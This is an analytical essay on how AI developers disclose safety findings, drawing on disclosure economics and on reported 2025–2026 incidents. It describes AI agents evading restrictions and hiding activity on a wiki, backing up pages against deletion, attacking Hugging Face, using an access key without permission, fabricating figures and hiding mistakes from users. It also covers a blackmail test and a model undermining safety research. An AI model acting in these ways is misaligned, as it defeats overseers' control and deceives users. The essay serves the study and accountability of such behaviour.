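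Supporters argued from experience that software companies often ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, or threatened to sue them, and that many acted only after the flaw became public. Attackers might already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy kept only the users from learning about it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" in a 2007 essay and argued that companies treat a secret flaw as a public relations problem.

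Scott Culp of Microsoft argued against full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He said that people who published attack code had given blueprints to the people who wrote that year's computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Administrators don't need to know how an attack works to install the fix, he wrote, so the details helped attackers more than defenders.

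Most of the field settled on *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-standing clearing house for such reports, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. Many companies now invite and pay for private reports, and OpenAI does this for flaws in its own products. Coordinated disclosure gives users a period in which attackers don't have the details. The finder can still publish when the time runs out, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

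Coordinated disclosure does not transfer well to AI models. In software, the person who finds a fault is often an outsider who can set a deadline for publishing it. An AI developer finds many of its models' faults in its own tests. If nobody else knows about a fault, nobody can threaten to publish it, and the company alone decides whether and when to disclose it.

Fixes are also harder to confirm in AI than in software. A software company can usually change the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works, but a retrained AI model that passes the original test may still fail a new one. If the developer has released the model for download, it cannot fix the existing copies. Requiring a fix before publication could therefore delay publication indefinitely, which is a good reason for OpenAI's decision to report incidents before it has fully dealt with them.

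The details also carry different risks. Describing a security flaw is dangerous because the description can give attackers most of what they need. Knowing that Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer in a made-up company is of almost no use to a criminal. Instructions that reliably defeat a model's safeguards would be very useful, and so might a full account of how an agent broke into a real system. Developers can usually publish what a model did, how often and under what conditions while withholding the method. Some capability findings are harder to publish in part, because the news that a model can do something dangerous may be enough to make people try it.

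Published AI test scenarios can also enter the training data of later models, as Anthropic's transcripts did, and spoil the test. This problem has no close parallel in software, and it gives developers some reason to keep part of their test sets private even when the contents could not help an attacker.

The Royal Society reached a similar position on research that someone could misuse. It recommended a "balanced and proportionate approach rather than a blanket prohibition", and noted that openness can improve security as well as weaken it. The risk of misuse justifies withholding some methods but is a poor reason to withhold a whole finding.

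### Publicity, concealment and trust

People who favour openness often say that concealment destroys trust. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect an institution of withholding information "for their own good", so limiting transparency to protect trust often reduces it. The wiki episode fits this pattern, since some of the coverage was about the company's silence as well as its agents.

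This argument applies only to concealments that are discovered. If a company hides a finding and nobody learns of it, trust does not change. The lasting harm is that outsiders keep making decisions without a fact they needed.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the link between openness and trust in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She observed that trust seemed to have receded in the same years that institutions became more open. She argued that deception rather than secrecy undermines trust, since people trust their doctors and relatives without full access to their affairs. Openness removes secrecy but may not reduce deception, and it can add to confusion by producing a flood of unsorted information. It can even encourage deception, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth".

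Her historical evidence is shaky. Elsewhere in the lectures, she doubts that people really trust less than they did, because they tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants but complain when their operations are late. If polls are poor evidence that trust has fallen, they are also poor evidence that openness failed to restore it. Her point about massaged records is stronger. An engineer who expects every test note to be reported in the news has a reason to write vaguer notes. This is an argument against publishing all internal messages, but a much weaker one against publishing findings.

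The argument for full disclosure does not depend on disclosure increasing trust. If a finding shows that a system is less reliable than people thought, they ought to trust it less. O'Neill wants people to place trust with good judgement, which they can do when they can trace a specific claim to its source and check it. She recommends that institutions give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. This resembles the case for auditors. However, she also asks whether auditors are trustworthy, and concludes that at some point people have to trust someone.

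O'Neill later sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's 2012 report, which set out four requirements for checkable information. "Mere disclosure of data has very little value", the group wrote. The report was about scientific data, but its requirements can also be used to assess a system card.

| Requirement | What it means | The blackmail result in the Claude Opus 4 card |
|---|---|---|
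| Accessible | People can readily find the information | Met in part: the card was public, but the description was on page 27 |
| Intelligible | Those who want to scrutinise it can understand it | Largely met: three paragraphs describe the scenario |
| Assessable | Readers can judge how reliable the claim is, and who is making it and why | Met in part: readers knew that Anthropic was testing its own product, but not how many runs it made |
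| Usable | Others can reuse the information for their own purposes | Largely unmet: the description would let another laboratory build a similar test, but not repeat the same one |

The report defines intelligibility relative to an audience, so a document may be intelligible to specialists but not to everyone else. Geoffrey Boulton, who chaired the working group, later told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2013) that openness must be "audience sensitive". Meeting these requirements takes more than publishing findings. A developer that posts hundreds of pages of unexplained results does little to help the outsiders whose decisions were the reason for publishing.

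### Openness and a false picture of science

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, went further than O'Neill. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denied that scientists have any basic obligation to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. He thinks non-experts who learn from scientists rely on two assumptions: that they should accept a claim if it meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to make only claims that meet those standards.

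John argues that the second assumption is fragile because many people have a false picture of how science works. They may think, for instance, that good scientists are never stubborn, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until enough evidence comes in. When they see real scientists at work, they may wrongly conclude that science as an institution is broken and reject claims that are true.

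His example is "Climategate". In 2009, just before a climate summit, a cache of emails between climate scientists became public. One mentioned a "trick" and an effort to "hide the decline", which looked like fraud to many readers. Moore, who retells the case, says that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing particularly unusual.

John concludes that experts should sometimes "well-lead" the public, steering people to true beliefs even if the experts must gloss over complications or sound more certain than they are. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, retells John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The villagers correctly come to believe that the sheep are in danger, and they act on that belief.

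The same worry can be raised about AI. If most people believe that a safe product is one whose tests found nothing wrong, they will punish the developer that tests hardest and publishes most, and reward the one that barely tests. Some of the anger at Anthropic in May 2025 looks like this. If the belief is common, publishing a blackmail result could leave people with a less accurate idea of which models are risky.

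Moore replies that well-leading speech works only on people who don't know about it, so experts can't defend the practice openly, and it does serious damage when someone exposes it. It also assumes that the audience already trusts the speaker. Moore adds that outsiders sometimes improve expert work. AIDS activists with no scientific training, for example, challenged researchers' ideas of how to run a good clinical trial, and such exchanges might produce better science.

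His main reply is that people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on "trust proxies", such as a newspaper, a campaign group or a parliamentary inquiry, to look more closely for them. After Climategate, eight investigations examined the affair, including one by a House of Commons committee. On this view, distrust can be productive because it leads to scrutiny and gives institutions a reason to behave well. The case is also a problem for John's argument because the scientists had not chosen to release the emails. Some of the emails discussed how to avoid requests for information, and this apparent evasion contributed to the bad impression.

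Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, thinks John has misdiagnosed the problem. People can now choose between scientists and many competing sources, so she adds a third assumption to his two, that the listener must give scientific institutions priority over their rivals. She argues that openness treats the public with respect and can help win that priority back. Her evidence for this is thin. She notes that The New York Times now explains how it verifies its reports, which shows that the newspaper values openness but not that openness makes readers trust it more.

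Figdor's reply on honesty is better. John himself condemns "wishful speaking", which means presenting poorly established claims to serve some purpose other than the truth, because it treats the audience's beliefs as mere means. She points out that the shepherd who shouts about a pack of wolves does the same to the villagers, though for a good cause. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, which he classes as a form of paternalism about knowledge.

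Whether or not John is right about climate scientists, the argument gives little support to an AI company. It applies when an institution works well and people wrongly think it doesn't. When a company reports on its own product, outsiders still need to find out whether the company works well, and its commercial interest could always explain a reassuring claim. A developer that softened a finding to protect its sales would also be engaging in wishful speaking by John's own definition. The argument is still relevant to how findings are presented. Publishing a finding can mislead people who misunderstand testing, so the developer should explain what the test was for and what a bad result means.

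### The minority who can use it

Nathan Lambert remarked that the people who need this information are a minority like him. If only specialists need the findings, developers could send them to specialists and spare everyone else the headlines. Goldman expressed a similar view when she wrote that transparency is about giving researchers, governments and policymakers a chance to keep the public safe. The Royal Society also put specialists first, judging that it takes far more effort to make data usable by the wider public than to make it available to fellow specialists. It wanted that effort concentrated where the public interest is strong.

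But someone would have to draw up the list of specialists. If the developer did it, it could again choose in its own favour by leaving out its harshest critics. Lambert works at AI2, a research institute outside the companies he comments on, so he would not be guaranteed a place. The most useful readers are also hard to predict. Simon Willison, a programmer with a blog, gave one of the best short accounts of the whistleblowing test.

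The public needs these specialists to work in the open, too. Moore's trust proxies are useful because people can choose whom to believe and watch them disagree. Restricting the Claude Opus 4 card to a closed group might have prevented some misleading headlines, but a reporter could not then have corrected them by comparing Sam Bowman's deleted post with the test on page 43. The public would have had only the word of one Anthropic employee against a crowd of angry replies.

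Lambert is talking about who needs the information, not who should be allowed to see it. His remark is a good reason to write the full report for specialists, with all the detail they require, and a separate short account for other readers, but it doesn't justify hiding the full report from anyone. A restricted list makes sense for methods that would help someone misuse a model, and an independent auditor would be better placed to keep that list than the developer.

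## Selective disclosure and what silence tells readers

A developer can fall short of full disclosure by withholding a finding, publishing it late or where few people will look, or publishing only the favourable part. In one economic theory, readers assume the worst about any gap, which forces nearly everyone to publish. The theory fails in several ways that matter for AI.

### Four ways to leave something out

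A finding that a company never publishes is the hardest omission to notice. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, critics noticed because they had expected one, but nobody expects a report on a training run they have never heard of. In 2026 OpenAI said nothing for weeks about AI agents that had taken over parts of a German wiki, and the public learned of the takeover only because outsiders went looking.

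A safety report may be complete but still come too late for the people who needed it. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for published safety results on Chinese AI models and found them for 31 releases. According to The Indian Express, only nine of those releases had results available at or before launch, so customers could start using the other 22 before the results came out.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an unfavourable safety statistic in its technical papers. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes the statistic as "buried" there. It put the model's rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, at up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said a separate risk-control system had solved the problem, but the essay describes getting dangerous instructions from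 the model on the company's website even so. "Buried" may be unfair, since a technical paper is a normal place for such a figure, but few people choosing a chatbot will read one.

Selective publication of favourable findings is hard to document, because someone has to know what was left out. Companies do have the opportunity to publish selectively. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI publishes excerpts from outside testers' reports by mutual agreement, but has the final say on what goes into its system cards.

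The closest recent case followed a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to examine the breach. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Readers of an outside review may assume that the reviewers chose its scope. The limited scope doesn't prove that OpenAI selected the flattering part, and an attack on another company is hardly flattering.

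A publisher can also disclose poor results without naming the models. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous. Customers can learn from anonymous results that the risk is common, but not which models to avoid.

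### A bad result under a reassuring headline

Critics sometimes object to how a company presents a result even when it has published everything. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this complaint about Anthropic. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

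The main example given by Simula's researchers is a result that Anthropic included in the card from the UK's AI safety institute. The institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers said Anthropic reported these declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that it had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

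The sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Simula's article gives only the ratio, which could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. If the rates were tiny, Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that the overall risk was still very low. But a reader who sees only a reassuring summary would probably assume that the new model was at least as safe as the old one on the main tests. Since the increase would change that reader's conclusion, the summary should have included it, along with the rates.

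Simula is fairer to Anthropic than this one example suggests. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and described the pattern as industry-wide. It could criticise the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had published it.

The comparison with older cards also showed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about *contamination*, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data and may inflate its scores. Simula still rated Anthropic's disclosure on contamination above that of OpenAI and Google. Comparing successive cards is an easy way to find missing information, but it works only if the company used to publish that information, so it can't reveal an omission by a developer that has never mentioned contamination.

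### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) explained why a seller might publish unflattering facts even when no law requires it. Their argument also applies to safety tests.

Suppose every developer has tested its model and received a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Readers give each silent developer the average score of all the silent developers. Each developer wants the highest rating it can get from readers.

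1. If everyone stays silent, readers rate everyone at 50. A developer with a score of 80 does better by publishing, as does every other developer above 50.
2. Once they have published, the silent developers are those from 0 to 50, and readers rate them at 25. Now everyone above 25 does better by publishing.
3. The average among the silent falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. At each step the best of the remaining developers leave the group.

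In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If unravelling worked perfectly, selective disclosure would be pointless, because readers would assume every silent developer had scored 0.

The argument assumes that publishing is free, that readers know a score exists and can trust a published one, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Let publishing cost a developer *c* points, for example through angry headlines, and let *t* be the score at which it does equally well either way. If it publishes, it ends up with *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, it joins the developers between 0 and *t*, whose average is *t*/2. So

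*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

With a backlash of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent and readers rate them at 10. With a backlash of 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent and readers rate them at 30. A developer with a score of 59 would then end up with 29 if it published and 30 if it didn't, so it stays silent even though readers will think it is much less safe than it is. If the backlash is 50 points or more, nobody publishes.

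This version assumes the same backlash for every developer, but people seldom get angry about good results. Suppose instead that only scores below 50 draw a 30-point backlash. Then every developer below 50 stays silent and everyone else publishes. Readers can tell which developers scored below 50, but not which of those scores are mediocre and which are dangerous.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered what happens when readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free again, but readers think there is an even chance that a developer ran no test, and that testing has nothing to do with how safe the model is. Take 200 developers. A hundred ran no test, have nothing to publish and would have scored 50 on average. The other hundred have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, so *t* of them are below *t*, with an average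 of *t*/2. If those *t* developers stay silent, the average score of everyone who is silent is

(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*).

A tested developer at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. Tested developers who score below about 41 therefore stay silent even though publishing is free. They can do this because about 71% of silent developers have no results, and readers cannot tell the two groups apart.

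If readers thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that a developer had run no test, the threshold would fall to about 24. A company with a bad score therefore benefits when the public doubts whether it tests its models at all. Requiring developers to state which tests they ran would reduce that benefit, even if they could still withhold the results.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

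All these calculations assume that readers work out exactly what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. A sender learned a number and either revealed it to a receiver or said nothing, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones. Senders could not lie, so the theory predicts that they would reveal every number except the lowest.

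Senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too favourably about the numbers they weren't shown, so senders gained by hiding bad ones.

Readers of AI news are probably less suspicious than the people in this experiment. Every receiver knew that a number existed and that the sender had chosen not to show it. Someone reading about a new model may not know that the developer ran a particular test, and news stories mostly cover what companies published. Readers also get little feedback, because they learn that a company withheld something only if the information later becomes public. Specialists who read every card are in a better position and can alert everyone else. A column on VoxEU,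 a site where economists write about policy, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

### Did backlash make developers quieter?

Anthropic drew anger for what it published about Claude Opus 4, and in May 2025 Goldman thought other companies would probably respond by disclosing less. She pointed to Google's delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's failure to publish one for GPT-4.1. But those date from March and April, before the backlash, so the backlash can't have caused them.

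After May, the largest developers kept publishing alarming test results. Anthropic released its blackmail study of 16 models in June. In September, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the company and Apollo Research had found behaviour "consistent with scheming" in controlled tests across frontier models. A similar finding had brought Anthropic its bad headlines. Both studies covered models from more than one developer, which may have made them less damaging to publish, because the companies looked like researchers studying a shared fault rather than developers whose own models were worse than their rivals'.

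The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with "continuous industry-leading transparency". The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. It noted that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so the companies may have been responding to the law more than to public opinion. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so the company can publish one without admitting that anything went wrong.

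*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a project that scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index itself, which added questions and companies that year. The index also covers many subjects besides safety tests, such as training data. The fall therefore doesn't show that developers started hiding frightening results.

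Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. If so, they have reason to publish only a bit more than the worst company does.

Overall, the prediction looks wrong for misalignment tests at the biggest developers, but the evidence includes only what they chose to publish. It would not include an alarming test that a developer decided to keep quiet about after seeing Anthropic's week of news coverage.

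### Telling the bad news first

Some experiments suggest that an organisation can reduce the backlash to bad news by disclosing it first, which lawyers call *stealing thunder*. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that damaging information about one side in a case did less harm with mock jurors when that side's own lawyer raised it first. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered a company more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when someone else did. People who found the company more credible also tended to think the crisis was less severe.

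Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. AI companies already face this problem, because people have suspected them since GPT-2 of publicizing their products' dangers as a marketing tactic. The experiments also mostly asked people to rate invented cases shortly after reading or hearing about them, and a company can't tell from a change in those ratings how many customers it would keep.

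More importantly, these studies compare an organisation that discloses its own bad news with one that somebody else exposes, so the news comes out either way. A developer with an embarrassing internal result can usually stay silent without anyone ever finding out, and Anthropic probably could have done so with the blackmail test.

Stealing thunder therefore helps a developer only if discovery is likely enough. In Verrecchia's example with a 30-point backlash, if silent developers also lose 10 points on average from the risk of exposure, the threshold falls from 60 to 40, where *t* − 30 equals *t*/2 − 10. Developers between 40 and 60 now publish. Outsiders who search for unreported incidents can thus make companies more open even about incidents the searchers would never have found.

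### Counting what is missing

SemiAnalysis made the largest recent attempt to measure how often AI companies disclose nothing about safety. In a report that reached the press in October 2026, it reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%) and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not meet its standard.

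To meet that strict standard, a result had to concern a specific model and report a number or a substantive conclusion on a subject such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but readers cannot learn from this how any one model performed.

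The 3.6% may look low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted models. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the total included 116 research models as well as 741 product models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released ten sizes of one model and published results only for the largest would score one out of ten. Companies also name and count their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank them. Counting only the most capable models might give a higher percentage. But the way SemiAnalysis counted versions can't explain its other finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

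The report gave no comparable figure for American developers. A headline that contrasted the 3.6% with the long system cards of Anthropic or OpenAI would compare every Chinese release since 2021 with a few American flagship models.

SemiAnalysis cautions that finding no published result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. As in Dye's model, readers who see no results for 813 releases can't tell which developers ran no tests and which disliked their results, so they are less suspicious of the second group.

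General statements are also common in company filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 companies in the United States. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many mentions were generic or included little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, though they were paying more attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. The rise in mentions doesn't mean that readers can now learn much from filings about how safe any particular system is.

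### The wiki incident

All these counts depend on what researchers can find in public documents. The German wiki is a rare case in which outsiders discovered an event that a developer had not disclosed, and could partly reconstruct when the developer learned of it.

In May 2026, AI agents working on timed web-search tasks began using old, open wikis to write to one another. Willison dates their first trial edits, on one wiki's practice page, to May 11. On May 24 they started posting on another, DSEwiki, where they exchanged answers, tried to predict the next questions, and shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half of the more than 3,700 names they used, such as "OpenAIResearcher", referred to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reports that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

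A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents responded by making backups. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* quotes a June 19 message in which one agent warned that the deletions seemed to be alphabetical and named a page further down the alphabet to use instead.

On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browsed the site the way a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI employees had found the activity and shut it down. If they are right, somebody at the company knew about it nearly eleven weeks before the public did, though this doesn't show whether senior management knew.

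Sydney Von Arx, who runs the nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their report with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on September 4 and gave Reuters the story exclusively. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, pointed out that two outsiders had found the edits on the open web. The headline isn't quite right, since the wiki's moderator had caught the agents in June, but he couldn't make OpenAI explain them.

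Accounts of what happened inside OpenAI differ. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений* reports that two sources told Reuters the company had known for weeks, and four more said that attempts to widen an internal review had met resistance, including from legal advisers. Nolan, describing the same Reuters story, writes that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation, which addresses the alleged resistance to the review more directly than the alleged pressure on employees.

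OpenAI also said it could not respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report in advance. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* countered that, if the anonymous sources were right, OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and didn't need the report to talk about it.

On September 5 OpenAI confirmed the episode and explained its silence. It said it had long treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards, and it saw the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had already described there. It had handled and announced the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because that breach harmed the security of two companies. OpenAI also said that the two events were unrelated and that the wiki activity would not have belonged in a report on the breach.

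This is partly right, since anyone who had read OpenAI's research would have known that its agents sometimes misbehave. But a website's owner can't tell from a general description of that tendency whether agents are using the site, and in September OpenAI was still notifying parties that its models had affected in smaller ways. The contrast with Hugging Face is also weaker than it sounds. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, as Fortune (2026) reported, before OpenAI had found out that its own agents were responsible. Because the breach was already public, OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. The wiki's moderator had told no journalists, and silence kept the matter out of public view for weeks.

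*OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI officials kept the incident secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The report is clearer about the timing than the motive, but if the fallout was the reason for the secrecy, this is the best example so far of backlash making a developer quieter.

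Within days of the story's publication, independent researchers had found further websites with traces of the agents, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones. Willison turned the researchers' data into a database that anyone could search. Other experts argued about what to call the agents' behaviour. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called it an attempted hack, a description OpenAI disputed.

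People also began to doubt what OpenAI had disclosed earlier. Nolan reported that the wiki episode had revived questions about the Hugging Face review, which was narrow in scope and involved only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that the reviewers depended on OpenAI for access and would want to stay on good terms with it. Those limits had existed in August, but readers had more reason to worry about them after learning that OpenAI had been silent about something else.

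After the Hugging Face breach, but before the story broke, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when it had arrived. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe. By then OpenAI had promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents.

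## Rules on what must be disclosed, and when

OpenAI used its discretion when it said nothing about the wiki incident. A reporting rule removes some of that discretion by settling five points in advance: what event triggers a report, who receives it, how soon, what it must contain, and whether the public sees it. The developer keeps its discretion on any point the rule leaves open. If a rule has a strict deadline but a vague trigger, for example, the developer can still decide that nothing reportable happened.

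### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, 2026, eleven days after it confirmed the wiki incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Staff had often waited to report several cases together, or had added them to a new model's system card.

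The policy covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, according to Khaleej Times. The criteria set no minimum level of harm, so OpenAI could no longer justify staying silent about an episode like the wiki by saying it was not a security incident.

OpenAI still decides what meets the criteria. Employees can flag a possible case, and The Indian Express reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation. The company plans to develop "more objective" criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which suggests that the current ones depend a good deal on judgement.

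The reported targets are six and twelve business days, and OpenAI has said that complex cases may take longer to investigate. Nobody outside the company can enforce the targets. The most recent case published with the framework had been known for about 27 business days before publication. The targets did not yet apply to that case, but OpenAI will have to become much faster to meet them.

Financial Express lists the six cases by the date on which OpenAI discovered them:

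- **April 16:** Agents sharing a task could not open each other's files, so they put them on public file-hosting sites, although the task called for local files only.
- **May 25:** A model looking for earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission. It failed to find the figures and made some up.
- **May 25:** A model correctly worked out a list of large lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source.
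- **May 25:** Models exchanged messages across separate training samples through an internal software repository.
- **July 9:** During the training of GPT-5.6, several copies of the model put instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user.
- **August 9:** An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries.

A lay reader can follow each of these stories, but can't tell from them how often such things happen. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* includes OpenAI's warning that the reports describe individual instances, and that they reflect neither how common misalignment is nor the full range or severity of cases under the framework. The figure of 27 summaries means little unless the reader also knows how many OpenAI checked.

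The same article quotes one model's instructions to an agent: "You do not answer to corporations or governments." Readers will remember that line longer than any warning about how often such behavior occurs. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI saw no such attempts by the version of GPT-6 Astra it released to the public.

OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the last six months, but CNA and The Indian Express date the earliest to October 2025. In that case a model uploaded a file and then tried to cite it, so it is probably the lakes case, which OpenAI discovered in May. If so, OpenAI did not notice the behaviour for about seven months and did not publish it for nearly four more. A reader who saw only the discovery date would miss the longer delay.

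### What Washington asks for

On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with authorities, repair any harm and prevent repeats, and said the process was "not optional", according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). President Trump had set up the force five days earlier to coordinate AI policy. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the force also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, but named no penalties.

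This was probably not a legal requirement. On October 17, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still discussing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until about February 1, 2027, 120 days from its creation, to send the president its recommendations. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

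The more careful federal work came on October 16, when three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their two main definitions:

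- A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose is to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.
- A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

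A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. The agencies also give examples outside computer security, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outside parties.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If someone hides a malicious instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies don't treat that as a control incident. The distinction is useful for research, because an agent that obeys an attacker has a different fault from one that oversteps unprompted. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the exclusion is a blind spot for the organisations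 that agents affect, and that the agencies wrote mainly for those who train and test agents. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but he is right about the audience.

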